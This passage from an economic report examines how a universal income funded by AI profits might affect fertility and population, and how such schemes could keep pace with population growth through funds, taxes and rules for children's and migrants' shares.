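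Geruso and Spears also compared women born in 1956 with those born in 1976 and found that rising childlessness explained 37% of the fall in completed fertility. The rest came from mothers having fewer children each. In India, childlessness explained only 9% of the differences in fertility between districts.

A universal income would probably not restore replacement fertility. Lottery wins in Taiwan and the dividend in Alaska mainly increased first births, but most of the decline in fertility is in second, third and later births. Payments for each child might do more, as in Quebec, where births of third children rose most. *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2026) similarly argues that modern life has made it cheap to have no children and more expensive to have a third.

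These 24 countries provide strong evidence that ordinary family policies don't return fertility to replacement level, but weaker evidence about a post-labor economy. The countries went through many of the same changes at about the same time, so they are not 24 separate tests, and in all of them having a child usually meant giving up some pay.

If fertility recovers, the timing will strongly affect the eventual size of the population. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term population projections*, modelled fertility staying low for a time and then returning to replacement level. If the return begins in 2125, the population settles at about 8 billion. If it begins in 2175, the population settles at between 2 and 4 billion, depending on how low fertility falls first. With no recovery and a long-run rate of 1.2 births per woman, as in East Asia today, the population would drop below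 1 billion by about 2340.

When fertility returns to replacement level after a decline, the population doesn't return to its earlier size. A universal income that raised fertility to 2.1 children per woman would therefore lead to a much larger population if it began before a century of decline than if it began after.

### Large families that run in families

The best argument against lasting decline is that people from large families tend to have more children themselves. Collins and Page added this tendency to the UN's model, using a heritability of 0.3 for family size. Heritability is the share of the variation between people that comes from genetic differences. Studies of twins and other relatives in low-fertility countries mostly put it between 0.2 and 0.4 for family size.

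Their argument relies on the fact that the average child comes from a larger family than the average woman has. Suppose half of women have one child and the other half have three. The average woman has two children, but three-quarters of the children belong to families of three, so the average child comes from a family of 2.5. If heritability is 0.3, the next generation's fertility moves 30% of the way from 2 to 2.5, to 2.15. In general:

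change per generation = heritability × (average family size among children − average number of children per woman)

Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard pattern for random counts, which makes the difference in the brackets always 1. In their equation, fertility in low-fertility countries therefore rises by 0.3 children per generation without limit, whether it starts at 1.2 or 3. If most families had two children, sizes would vary less than in a Poisson distribution and fertility would rise more slowly.

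In one projection that adds inherited differences in family size to a UN model, world fertility is 2.21 children per woman at the end of the century, compared with 1.82 in the original model. The population reaches 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion and is still growing. The estimated chance that it stabilises this century is less than 5%.

The model implies that fertility in a country like the United States should rise by about 0.1 per decade, but the American rate fell from about 1.84 in 2015 to 1.57 in 2025. Inheritance may still have raised fertility, but if so, other changes lowered it by several times as much. The economist Robin Hanson also objects in *How Long Will Population Fall?* that the model assumes fertility would soon stop falling, at a level near replacement, even without the effect of inheritance.

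Some of the evidence for inheritance may also reflect the age at which people start having children. Collins and Page cite a study of Danes born in 1968 and 1969, in which the 8.8% with four or more siblings had 15.1% of the cohort's children by the end of 1994, when the cohort was only 25 or 26. If those from large families simply started earlier, their share would have fallen as the others caught up.

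Collins and Page acknowledge that new ways of living, such as those brought by robotics, AI and very attractive virtual reality, could hold fertility down. They think selection could still outweigh these effects, because people whose families stayed large through earlier changes make up a growing share of the population. But a trait that led people to have large families in one environment might not in the next. In Denmark, the heritability of women's fertility rose from close to zero to as much as 0.4 or 0.5 within a few decades around 1900.

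### How many children keep the pattern

Culture can pass on large families too, especially in religious groups. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, reply that this guarantees growth only if enough of the children copy their parents. If nobody joins from outside, a high-fertility group grows only when:

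share of children who keep the pattern × children per woman > 2.1

Suppose 1% of people belong to a group that has 5 children per woman, while everyone else has 1.5. If all the group's children keep the pattern, the ratio of the group to everyone else rises 3.3-fold each generation. The group's share of the population grows from 1% to 3%, 10%, 27% and then 55%, making it the majority after four generations, or about 120 years. The total population falls by about 43% over the first three generations, then starts to grow again.

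To grow, the group must keep more than 42% (2.1/5) of its children. In the table, those who leave average 1.5 children per woman, like everyone else, and the first generation is set at 100.

| Share of children who keep the pattern | Group's growth per generation | Group's share after 4 generations | Group's share after 8 generations | Size of the eighth generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | ×2.38 | 55% | 99% | 1,040 |
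| 80% | ×1.90 | 30% | 70% | 249 |
| 50% | ×1.19 | 6% | 20% | 21 |
| 40% | ×0.95 | 3% | 6% | 11 |

A group that keeps half its children as members never becomes the majority. Its share levels off at about 29%, because the people who leave keep adding to the rest of the population. The total population eventually grows, but only after falling by almost 80% over roughly 240 years. If the group keeps 40% of its children, its share still rises for a time while its numbers shrink, because the rest of the population is shrinking faster. A group's rising share is therefore not enough to show that it will reverse the population decline.

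Arenberg and colleagues give an example in which people can also join the high-fertility group. Women in the group have 1.2 daughters each, 80% of whom stay, while other women have 0.33 daughters each, 25% of whom join. The population shrinks in the long run, but only by about 1.3% per generation. If 82% stayed, it would grow. Their model shows only that long-run decline is possible.

The case for decline rests more on falling fertility in high-fertility groups. Arenberg and colleagues looked at 48 mostly poorer countries, with 60% of the world's births, and found that the number of children women had by age 30 was falling in all but two. It was also falling in all 16 groups of Indian women, divided by region, religion, schooling and whether they lived in a town. If a group's fertility falls from 5 to 3 children per woman, the share of its children who must stay in the group for it to grow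 rises from 42% to 70%.

Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but their completed fertility also fell by about 20% between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who describe themselves as religious dropped from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

Averages for all religious people can hide small groups that behave very differently. The Amish, a Christian community in North America, grew from about 5,000 members in 1900 to around 400,000 now, because they have large families and most of their children stay. If their numbers kept doubling every 20 years or so, they would outnumber today's American population in about two centuries. They would probably have to change a great deal, since there isn't enough farmland or isolation for hundreds of millions of people to live as the Amish do now. But a single group that kept growing at this rate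 would be enough to end the population decline.

### A universal income and very large families

A universal income that includes children would remove most of the economic penalty for having a very large family. In the earlier example, a couple with five children would earn $15,000 a year in wages, while the children's goods would cost $60,000.

In a post-labor economy that paid each person $10,000 a year, the same family of seven would get $70,000 and have $10,000 left for the parents after the children's expenses. A couple with two children would have $16,000 left. Each additional child would cost the parents $2,000 a year, instead of $21,000 in goods and lost pay.

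No study has measured whether removing the financial penalty for having many children would make large families more common. People who have five or more children despite the cost may be following religious teaching, and money might not change how many they want. Others may have stopped at four because they couldn't afford a fifth.

The income could also affect how many children stay in the group, but it isn't clear whether more or fewer would stay. Someone who grows up in a strict religious community may leave for a career, and that reason would disappear if there were no careers. But leaving would become easier, because a young adult with an income would no longer depend on relatives for a home or a job. In the two-group example, if the share who stay fell from 50% to 40%, a growing group would start to shrink, even if its women still had 5 children each.

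Some groups might also refuse the money. Many Amish object to government benefits on religious grounds, and the United States exempts them from its social security system.

The payments would also go to everyone else, and their effect on that larger group could matter sooner. If they raised fertility in the other 99% from 1.5 to 1.8 children per woman, the first generation of children would be about 19% larger. Raising the 1% group's fertility from 5 to 6 instead would make that generation only about 0.7% larger. A small group with very large families could shape the population within a few centuries, but it would hardly affect how many people share the income in the first few decades.

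The end of work could make family size more heritable. If careers and money no longer limited how many children people had, differences in how much people want children might explain more of the differences in family size. If heritability rose above 0.3, population would grow faster than Collins and Page projected. This is speculation, and new forms of entertainment or companionship could just as easily lower heritability.

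### Much longer lives

Longer lives increase population without more births. If the number of births stays constant, the population eventually equals births per year multiplied by the average length of life. With 100 million births a year, the population would be 8 billion if people live to 80 on average and 12 billion if they live to 120.

This 50% increase happens only once, but low fertility shrinks the population every generation. At 1.5 children per woman, each generation is about 29% smaller than the one before, so a little over one generation of decline would cancel the increase. Spears and colleagues assumed that life expectancy would eventually reach 100 worldwide, and found that the population shrank in much the same way with a life expectancy of 120.

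If fertility stayed at 1.5, population growth would be limited even if nobody died. Each generation would be smaller than the last, and all of them together would total less than four times the size of the first. If fertility stayed above replacement, a population in which nobody died would grow without limit.

These calculations assume that people still have their children at about the same ages. If medicine made it possible for women to have children at 60, some might have more children. Others might have the same number later, which would lengthen the time between generations and slow the population's growth or decline.

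In the near term, longer lives could affect a universal income more than births do. If life expectancy rose from 80 to 100 and births stayed constant, the number of people entitled to the income would eventually rise by a quarter. At the pooled lottery rate, the income paid to adults would add only about 2.5% to American births.

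## Whether an AI-funded income can keep up with population

A larger population reduces the payment per person only if the number of recipients grows faster than the money available. A government can affect both by choosing which profits to tax or which assets to own, and by deciding whether children and newcomers get a full payment.

### Current proposals

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would give the American public half of the country's largest AI companies through a one-time 50% tax on their stock. The tax would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, according to Fortune (2026). *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) estimates that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America a little over $1,000 a year. Paying everyone $10,000 a year at the same rate would take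 a fund of nearly $70 trillion.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes several other American plans. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology companies to contribute to a fund for workers and infrastructure, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax. Virginia lawmakers have approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Alex Bores, a New York politician, has proposed direct payments to Americans (Axios, *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*, 2026). In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne proposed a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

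OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund, which Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* describes as covering every citizen, including people with no investments. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also recommends corporate taxes on AI earnings and higher capital gains taxes for top earners. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want a public stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. If the companies' shares lost value, the dividend would probably shrink.

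The plans differ in whom they would pay. Sanders would pay everyone in America, and OpenAI's fund would cover citizens. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, a scenario in which governments sell permits to build robots and computing hardware and share out the proceeds. According to a report on Webull, those payments would go to American adults, starting at $45,000 each in 2032. Leaving out children reduces the number of recipients by about a fifth, even if birth rates don't change.

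### Which sources of money would last

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* models an economy in which AI can do every essential task. Software is easy to copy, so it becomes abundant, and production depends on how many chips and robots there are to run it. The owners of that hardware eventually receive nearly all income. In this model, a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, would help at first but later raise almost nothing relative to output.

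Taxes on capital, or publicly owned shares in it, would keep pace with the economy in that model. Shares do so automatically, but a tax-funded payment needs a rule linking it to capital income, and capital owners would have a reason to lobby for a weaker rule. If people could sell their public shares, ownership would become concentrated again, so the paper recommends making the shares non-transferable. Companies might move capital abroad to escape either policy. One proposed remedy is to base each company's contribution on its domestic sales.

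*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) proposes relying on consumption taxes first, while people still buy most of what the economy produces. If independent AI systems later used much of the output for their own purposes, a tax on human consumption would miss it, and governments would have to tax those systems' capital directly. In the simplest version of their model, the best rate for this capital tax equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year.

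The AI systems would reinvest the other 96%, so the tax base could grow. If their capital earned 20% a year, it would grow by about 15% a year after the tax. With a return of 5%, it would grow by only 0.8%, and the payment per head would slowly fall if population grew any faster. Korinek and Lockwood keep the population fixed, so they don't adjust their 4% for population growth.

### How capable AI would have to be

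Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, calculates how productive AI must become before the government's share of AI profits could pay for a universal income. In the model, machines do 42% of the economy's tasks, people do the rest, and no new jobs appear. Capability is AI's productivity in the automated tasks relative to the machines that came before it. The budget balances when:

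cost of the income / output = Θ × (1 − c) × R

R is AI's capital income as a share of output, and it rises as AI becomes more capable. Θ is the share of that income that the public receives, through taxes or ownership. The fraction c goes to operating costs.

Nayebi estimates that paying every American adult $12,000 a year would cost $3.1 trillion, or about 11% of output. With a public share of 14.5%, based on the effective corporate tax rate, AI in the model could fund this payment once it is five to six times as productive as earlier automation. It would reach that level in about 2038 if its capability doubled every five years from 2025, or by about 2028 if it doubled every year.

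This result is impossible under the model's own assumptions. If operating costs take half of what AI capital earns, a public share of 14.5% gives the government about 7 cents of each dollar earned. For the government to raise 11% of output, AI capital would have to earn about 152% of output, which is more than the whole economy produces. At that level of costs, a 14.5% share could therefore never pay for this income, however capable AI became.

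A larger public share avoids the problem. If the public share were one-third, AI capital would have to earn about two-thirds of output, and the threshold would fall to about three times the earlier level of productivity. This result is more useful, but the government would have to more than double its share.

The threshold also falls if a few companies dominate the market, because they make larger profits for the government to tax. But part of those profits would come from higher prices, so the $12,000 would buy less.

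Nayebi's model has no term for population growth. Paying children the same $12,000 would raise the cost to about $4.1 trillion, or 14% of output. The required capability would rise by about a fifth, which would take about 16 more months to reach if capability doubled every five years. Population growth would raise the cost in the same way, but in this model it could also raise output, because more people could do more work on the 58% of tasks that machines can't do, a benefit that a post-labor economy would lose.

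### Phasing out work

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) consider how a society should stop relying on human labour. They call labour economically redundant when machines that can replace a worker cost less than the worker needs to survive, so nobody could live on a market wage.

If the aim is to maximise total wellbeing, they find that people with low productivity and little job satisfaction should stop working first, because these people add the least to output and give up the least by leaving. Payments should not depend on having a job, because that would push people into work of little value. As more people came to need support, testing who needed it would also become less useful, which strengthens the case for a universal income. Anyone who liked working could continue.

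Any baby boom caused by the end of wages might start among the parents who stop earning first, because raising a child would no longer lose them any wages. Those could be low-paid parents, but employers would decide which jobs ended first, and AI may replace many well-paid office workers before it replaces cleaners or carers.

### The payment per head

If *s* is the share of output that a government pays out, *Y* is output and *N* is the number of recipients, then:

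payment per head = sY / N

When *s* is constant, the payment grows at the growth rate of output minus that of population. If output grows by 3% a year and population by 1%, the payment grows by about 2%.

In today's economy, population growth also raises output, because most children grow up to work. A country with twice as many people usually has about twice as much output, so the payment per head hardly changes. In a post-labor economy, another person would add one to *N* and almost nothing to *Y*. A shrinking population would likewise barely reduce output, so each remaining person would get more.

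A fertility rate can be turned into an approximate population growth rate by assuming that a generation lasts 30 years:

population growth per year = ln(total fertility rate / 2.1) / 30

For example, at 3 children per woman, each generation is 1.43 times the size of the one before (3/2.1), so the population grows about 1.2% a year. The table shows how fast the payment per head would grow at three levels of fertility.

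| Growth of output | 1.6 children (population −0.9%) | 3 children (population +1.2%) | 6 children (population +3.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.9% | −1.2% | −3.5% |
| 1% | +1.9% | −0.2% | −2.5% |
| 3% | +3.9% | +1.8% | −0.5% |
| 10% | +10.9% | +8.8% | +6.5% |

These are long-run rates, which ignore a country's current mix of ages and its child mortality.

At 10% output growth, the payment rises quickly even if women have six children each. Fertility matters most when output grows slowly. With no growth, six children per woman would halve the payment about every 20 years.

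The effects of cash on births are small on this scale. The next table starts from the American fertility rate of 1.57 and applies estimates from earlier sections. If *s* is constant, the payment per head stays the same when output grows at the rate in the last column.

| Assumed effect of the income | Total fertility rate | Population growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.57 | −1.0% |
| Adults' payments, at the pooled lottery rate | 1.61 | −0.9% |
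| As large as in the Alaskan cohort that responded most | 1.67 | −0.8% |
| $10,000 a year per child, a third of the effect lasts | 1.8 | −0.5% |
| $10,000 a year per child, the whole effect lasts | 2.2 | +0.2% |
| Simple model, with a universal income replacing the whole wage | 2.8 | +1.0% |

In the first four rows the population still shrinks, so the payment per head would rise even if output never grew again. The boom in the last row would need only 1% annual growth to keep the payment per head from falling. The simple model's most extreme case, 5.6 children per woman, would need 3.3%, which is faster than most rich countries grow today. No study has found an effect anywhere near that large, but none has tested a full income in an economy without wages.

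A rise in births would also add recipients slowly. Annual births in the United States equal about 1% of the population. If they rose by 15%, the number of recipients after 20 years would be only about 3% higher than otherwise. One year of 3% growth in output would pay for the additional recipients.

An AI-funded income would be harder to sustain in the countries with the fastest-growing populations. Population grows by about 1.9% a year at Rwanda's fertility rate of 3.7, and by 3% or more at Chad's rate of 6.0. These countries own few AI companies or data centres, and much of the profit from AI used there could go abroad. If each country's fund were limited to its own AI wealth, the countries where the number of recipients was growing fastest would have the least money.

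### Three promises a government could make

A government could promise everyone a fixed amount adjusted for inflation, a fixed share of output, or the earnings of a fund. Suppose each scheme starts by paying $10,000 per person, at a cost of 10% of output. The fund pays out its whole return after inflation, so its real value and total payout stay the same. The table compares the schemes after 30 years.

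| Children per woman | Growth of output | Fixed amount: cost as a share of output | Fixed share: payment per head | Fund: payment per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0% | 7.6% | $13,100 | $13,100 |
| 3 | 0% | 14.3% | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| 6 | 0% | 28.6% | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| 1.6 | 3% | 3.1% | $31,900 | $13,100 |
| 3 | 3% | 5.9% | $17,000 | $7,000 |
| 6 | 3% | 11.8% | $8,500 | $3,500 |

Only the promise of a fixed amount can bankrupt a government. With six children per woman and a stagnant economy, the cost would reach the whole of output after about 66 years. In a growing economy, the payment stays affordable, but recipients fall further behind. With 1.6 children per woman and 3% growth, the $10,000 would shrink from 10% of average output per head to about 3%.

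A government can always afford to pay out a fixed share of output, but this guarantees nobody a minimum income. If output stagnated while population grew, each person's payment would shrink in proportion. Payments could also drop suddenly in a recession, and people couldn't make up the difference with wages. A government could keep a reserve for bad years, but it would eventually run out if population kept growing faster than output.

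A fund that spends its whole return does worst when population grows, because its total payout never rises. Economic growth doesn't help unless it also raises the fund's rate of return. The remedy is to reinvest part of the return:

share of the fund it can spend each year = real return − population growth

With a return of 5% and population growth of 1.2%, the fund could spend 3.8% of its value each year and keep the payment per head constant. For the payment to keep up with average incomes, the fund could spend only its return minus the growth rate of output. Sanders's 5% dividend would achieve either goal only if the AI companies' shares returned more than 5% after inflation.

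All three promises become easier to keep when the population shrinks. A fund could even pay out more than it earned, because it would have fewer people to support each year.

### When land or energy limits output

Machines still need sites, materials and power, so output can't grow exponentially forever. Suppose AI raised output a hundredfold and output then stopped growing. At three children per woman, population growth would bring the payment per head back to its original level after about 390 years. At six, it would take about 130 years. This is close to what Malthus feared, but it requires fertility to stay well above the replacement level of 2.1 for centuries. At 1.57 children per woman, the population would eventually shrink, and the payment per head would rise beyond the hundredfold gain.

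Shortages could appear much sooner in particular markets. At three children per woman, land per person falls by 30% with each generation, however many goods the machines make. Recipients might have plenty of clothes and entertainment but spend most of their income on rent. Even a payment that kept up with average prices could fall behind the price of a home.

A land tax could return some of that rent to residents. Korinek and Juelfs favour taxing land because its supply is fixed, so the tax doesn't reduce it. Revenue would also rise as a growing population pushed up rents, though the tax wouldn't create any more space. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* also discusses energy taxes, whose advantage is that electricity is easy to measure. But it cites research that natural resources receive less than 5% of income, a share that has been roughly flat, so a land tax might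 not pay for a full income unless land became much scarcer.

### Rules for children's shares

How much a scheme pays for children affects both the incentive to have them and how well they live. The table compares five rules for a couple in which each adult gets $10,000 a year. It measures living standards by dividing household income by household size, using a common scale from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that counts the first adult as 1, a second as 0.5 and each child under 14 as 0.3. On this measure, a couple without children has a living standard of $13,300.

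| Rule for children | Extra income from a third child | Living standard with 2 children | Living standard with 5 children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full share | $10,000 | $19,000 | $23,300 |
| Half share | $5,000 | $14,300 | $15,000 |
| Full for two, half for the third, a quarter after that | $5,000 | $19,000 | $16,700 |
| Full for two, nothing after that | $0 | $19,000 | $13,300 |
| Nothing until adulthood | $0 | $9,500 | $6,700 |

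On the OECD scale, a couple living on $20,000 needs another $4,000 a year for each child to maintain its living standard. The earlier example used $12,000 because that couple lived on $60,000. If each child received a full adult share, the poorer couple would get much more than the child needs, and each birth would make the family better off. Paying 40% of an adult's share would leave the family's living standard unchanged, but it wouldn't compensate the parents for the time they give up.

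Lower amounts for later children would reduce the incentive to have a very large family without affecting most parents. They could partly reflect the lower cost of raising later children, since siblings share rooms and pass on clothes. But payments for later children raised births most in Quebec, so reducing them would work against a country's efforts to slow a population decline.

If the government locked the child's share in an account until age 18, $10,000 a year at 2% interest would grow to about $214,000. The delay would weaken the incentive to have a child but would not reduce the scheme's long-run cost, because the government would still owe the money.

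Cutting children's shares mostly moves money from families with children to everyone else. Children are about a fifth of American residents, so halving their shares would free about a tenth of the budget, enough to raise adult payments by around 12%. By the earlier estimates, the resulting fall in births would slow population growth by only about 0.2 percentage points a year. Slower growth would take more than half a century to raise payments by as much as the cut would immediately.

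### Migration as a source of new recipients

Migration can add recipients much faster than births do. The US Census Bureau estimates that in the year to July 2024, about 2.8 million more people moved to the United States than left, while births exceeded deaths by only about 500,000. Migration varies a lot from year to year. For comparison, the pooled lottery estimate implies about 90,000 additional American births a year, and a $10,000 payment for each child might lead to around 500,000 if a third of its effect lasted.

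A universal income could itself attract migrants. Today, most people who move to a rich country have to find a job or rely on relatives, and many pay more in tax as a result. In a post-labor economy, a newcomer would receive the payment without adding to output, like a newborn. If a scheme had $3.4 trillion a year for 340 million people and 100 million more moved in, the annual payment would drop from $10,000 to about $7,700 per person. At three births per woman, the same drop would take about 22 years.

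Large differences in payments between countries would give people more reason to migrate. In *AI 2040*, according to Webull, American adults would start at $45,000 a year, while adults in most other countries would get an average of $1,200. More generous payments abroad would reduce the pressure to move, and a single worldwide scheme would remove it. Because migration doesn't change the world's population, a worldwide scheme would only have to keep up with births and longer lives.

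A national scheme could limit new recipients by restricting entry or by making newcomers wait, as Alaska's does. A country could instead phase in the payment, adding a tenth of the full amount for each year of residence. Over the first ten years, a newcomer would cost about half as much as one paid in full from arrival.

Waiting periods are harsher in an economy without jobs. New Alaskans can live on wages until their first dividend, but someone who moved to a post-labor economy might have no income at all. If the wait were long, mainly people with savings or relatives to support them could move there. Paying only citizens would be more restrictive still. In the Emirates, it would exclude most residents, who are migrants, so the income would not be universal in the sense used here.

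Rules for newcomers also affect children. If a baby born in the country qualified at once but the parents had to wait ten years, a newly arrived couple could get an income only by having a child. That would be a far stronger incentive than any baby bonus. Making the baby wait too would remove the incentive, but would leave the poorest children in the country without an income.

### The case against limiting children's shares

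Under the adults-only rule in the table, a child in a family of seven would have half the living standard of a childless couple, and the parents could not take a second job to make up the difference. A limit like this would make children poor to influence a decision that they had no part in and that adults had already made.

Britain tried something similar from 2017, when it stopped paying the child part of its main means-tested benefits for most third and later children. This cost families around £3,000 a year for each child affected. A study led by the social policy researcher Mary Reader found only a small fall in births, so the policy mainly made large families poorer. The government decided in 2025 to end the limit. British parents could still earn wages, so a similar limit might reduce births more in a post-labor economy, but it would also increase poverty more.

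Limits also threaten reproductive freedom. When most people live on wages, a benefit cut puts pressure on poor parents but leaves them other ways to get by. A government that provided nearly all of a family's income would have far more power over its choices. People who owned a lot of capital could still have as many children as they liked, while the pressure would fall most heavily on religious communities with very large families, some of which would see the policy as an attack on their faith.

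Supporters of limits can reply that declining to pay for a child is different from forbidding one. If a fixed share of output funds the income, each new recipient reduces the others' payments by a total of $10,000 a year, or $800,000 over 80 years. Parents don't bear that cost, so they may have more children than they would if they did. This argument is strongest when each child receives a full share, which pays poor parents more than a child needs. It supports cutting the excess, but not the amount that keeps a child out of poverty.

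The argument is also weak while the population is shrinking. At American fertility rates, everyone's payment could rise for decades even if output didn't grow, so a government would have no shortage to prevent. If births rose enough to cause a shortage, dividing a fixed share of output among more people would automatically make every payment slightly smaller, for adults as well as children.

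## What post-labor scenarios assume about population

Limiting children's shares of a universal income would make sense only if the number of recipients grew faster than output. Writers on economies without work disagree about whether that will happen, and many don't discuss population. Some assume it stays constant, some expect it to fall while AI makes up for the decline, and some expect it to grow until it uses up any surplus, whether through more children or through copies of computer programs.

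### A steady population

The economist John Maynard Keynes made a steady population a condition of abundance. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that, with "no important increase in population", living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times higher within a century, and so little work would be left that people might share it out in 15-hour weeks. He listed "our power to control population" first among four things that would set the pace of progress, ahead of avoiding war, trusting science and saving enough. In *The Economic Eugenicism of John Maynard Keynes*, Hernandez argues that eugenic ideas link Keynes's early work on population control to his later economics.

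Keynes's prediction about incomes roughly came true, even though his condition that population not grow much was not met. Since 1930 the world's population has quadrupled and the American population has nearly tripled, yet incomes in Britain and the United States have risen roughly four- to sixfold. Population growth did less harm than Keynes feared, largely because most of the extra people worked. In a post-labor economy, extra people would receive income without adding output, so his condition could matter more than it has so far.

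Recent models of AI and growth often fix the population without making it a condition. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, set the supply of labour at 1 and leave it there. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can. Once it arrives in their model, output is:

output = A × (K + L)

Because machines accumulate and people don't, labour soon makes almost no difference to output. In the main AGI scenario, output ends up growing by 18% a year. Even if women had six children each, population would grow by only about 3.5% a year and the universal income per person would still rise by more than 14%, so ignoring births does no harm at that rate of growth.

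Population size matters more in Korinek and Suh's extension of their model, which adds a resource that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals. Growth can then stall, and each additional person would reduce everyone else's share of a fixed total. Korinek and Suh still hold the population constant in this version.

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) also treats human skill as a fixed quantity. By the estimates he cites, a human brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, while the world's computers might eventually reach 10^54. At the higher figure, eight billion brains come to about 10^28, so even a population a thousand times larger would add almost nothing to output. Restrepo suggests sharing the gains through a universal income or public ownership of computing power.

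One exception is *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, in which births respond to the economy. It finds that AI slightly raises births, as described earlier, and that longer lives reduce them because people save more for a longer retirement. A secure universal income would remove much of the need to save for old age, so this effect might be weaker in a post-labor economy.

The evidence on cash and births supports part of the fixed-population assumption. An income paid to adults would probably change births too little to affect these models' results within a few decades. But nothing suggests that population will hold steady. At the American fertility rate of 1.57, a country without migration would eventually shrink by about 60% a century. Models that assume a fixed population would then underestimate the payment per head, since fewer people would share the money.

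### Fewer people and fewer ideas

A falling population is less safe if the economy still relies on people to invent things. Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same design. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and that depends on how many people have been looking for them. He writes this as:

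growth rate of knowledge = α × N^λ × A^(−β)

N is the number of people and A is now the stock of knowledge. α is a constant, and λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as knowledge accumulates, and Jones uses values of about 2 to 3. If N keeps growing, knowledge can keep growing. If N shrinks, the flow of new ideas falls toward zero and living standards level off while the population dwindles. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet".

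The ceiling depends on how fast the population falls:

eventual income / income today = (1 + βg / λη)^(1/β)

Here *g* is the current growth rate of productivity and η is the yearly rate of population decline. If both are 1%, income per person eventually levels off 60 to 90% above today's. Half of that gain would come within about 50 to 75 years.

The table applies the formula to the fertility rates from the previous section, assuming that productivity now grows by 1% a year and that every country producing new ideas has the same fertility rate.

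| Assumed effect of a universal income | Total fertility rate | Population change per year | Eventual income per person, relative to today |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.57 | −1.0% | 1.6 to 1.9 times |
| Adults' payments, at the pooled lottery rate | 1.61 | −0.9% | 1.6 to 2.0 times |
| $10,000 a year per child, a third of the effect lasts | 1.8 | −0.5% | 1.9 to 2.5 times |
| $10,000 a year per child, the whole effect lasts | 2.2 | +0.2% | No ceiling, but long-run growth below 0.1% a year |

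A universal income would do little to prevent stagnation in Jones's model. Payments to adults would barely raise the ceiling on living standards, and although payments for children could remove it, growth would still be far below the 2% a year that the United States has averaged for 150 years.

Jones does give a reason to pay parents. When couples decide how many children to have, they don't count the ideas a child might one day contribute to everyone else, so they may have fewer children than would be best for society. A payment could correct this. But in his main example, if a government waits until productivity growth has fallen below about 0.1% a year, even the best policy ends in an Empty Planet, because by then another person adds too little to the stock of knowledge.

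He also considers whether people could get richer just by dividing the existing machines among fewer owners. Machines wear out by at least 3 to 5% a year, while populations shrink by perhaps 1%, so the machines would be gone long before the people were. But in a post-labor economy, machines could build their own replacements. The payment per person could then rise as the population fell, even without new inventions.

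### AI researchers

Jones says his result is not a forecast, and AI is the first of the possible ways to avoid it that he mentions. In a talk published as the San Francisco Fed's *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), he said AI was already making him more productive at finding ideas and that the future could bring "billions of virtual research assistants".

Restrepo works out what happens if AI can do all scientific work. The stock of knowledge then grows with computing power instead of population:

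growth of output = growth of computing power × (1 + 1/β)

If β is 3 and computing power grows by 3% a year, output grows by 4% a year, of which 1 percentage point comes from new technology. Growth can continue indefinitely while the population shrinks, as long as people or machines keep adding computers.

Others expect much faster progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same equation as Jones but replaces the number of people with an effective number of researchers that includes AI. If that number grew fivefold each year for a decade, technology would advance as much as it normally does in more than 300 years.

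Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* describes a loop that operated until about 1880, in which new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke when families in richer countries began having fewer children. AI could restore it, because higher output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. The lottery studies suggest that extra income now leads people to have very few extra children, so a universal income would not restart the old loop.

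AI might take over work gradually. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Computers can solve equations almost instantly, but growth will not speed up much until they can also do nearly all the other tasks involved. In a model by Jones and Chris Tonetti, summarised by Princeton (2026), explosive growth takes decades to arrive even if machines eventually automate everything. Ideas could also become so hard to find that better researchers achieve less. In GovAI's *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*, the economist Ben Jones compares AI to a better fisherman at a pond that may be running out of fish.

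However, a delay of a few decades would not make birth rates decisive. In Charles Jones's model, productivity growth falls from 1% to about 0.4 or 0.5% after 30 years if the population shrinks by 1% a year. It still falls to about 0.5 or 0.6% if the population stays constant, because ideas become harder to find. A baby boom would help even less in that time, since a child born today wouldn't start a research career for about 25 years. The evidence on births supports the premise that populations will shrink and that cash is unlikely to reverse this, but it can't show how fully AI will replace human researchers.

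### The case for gradual decline

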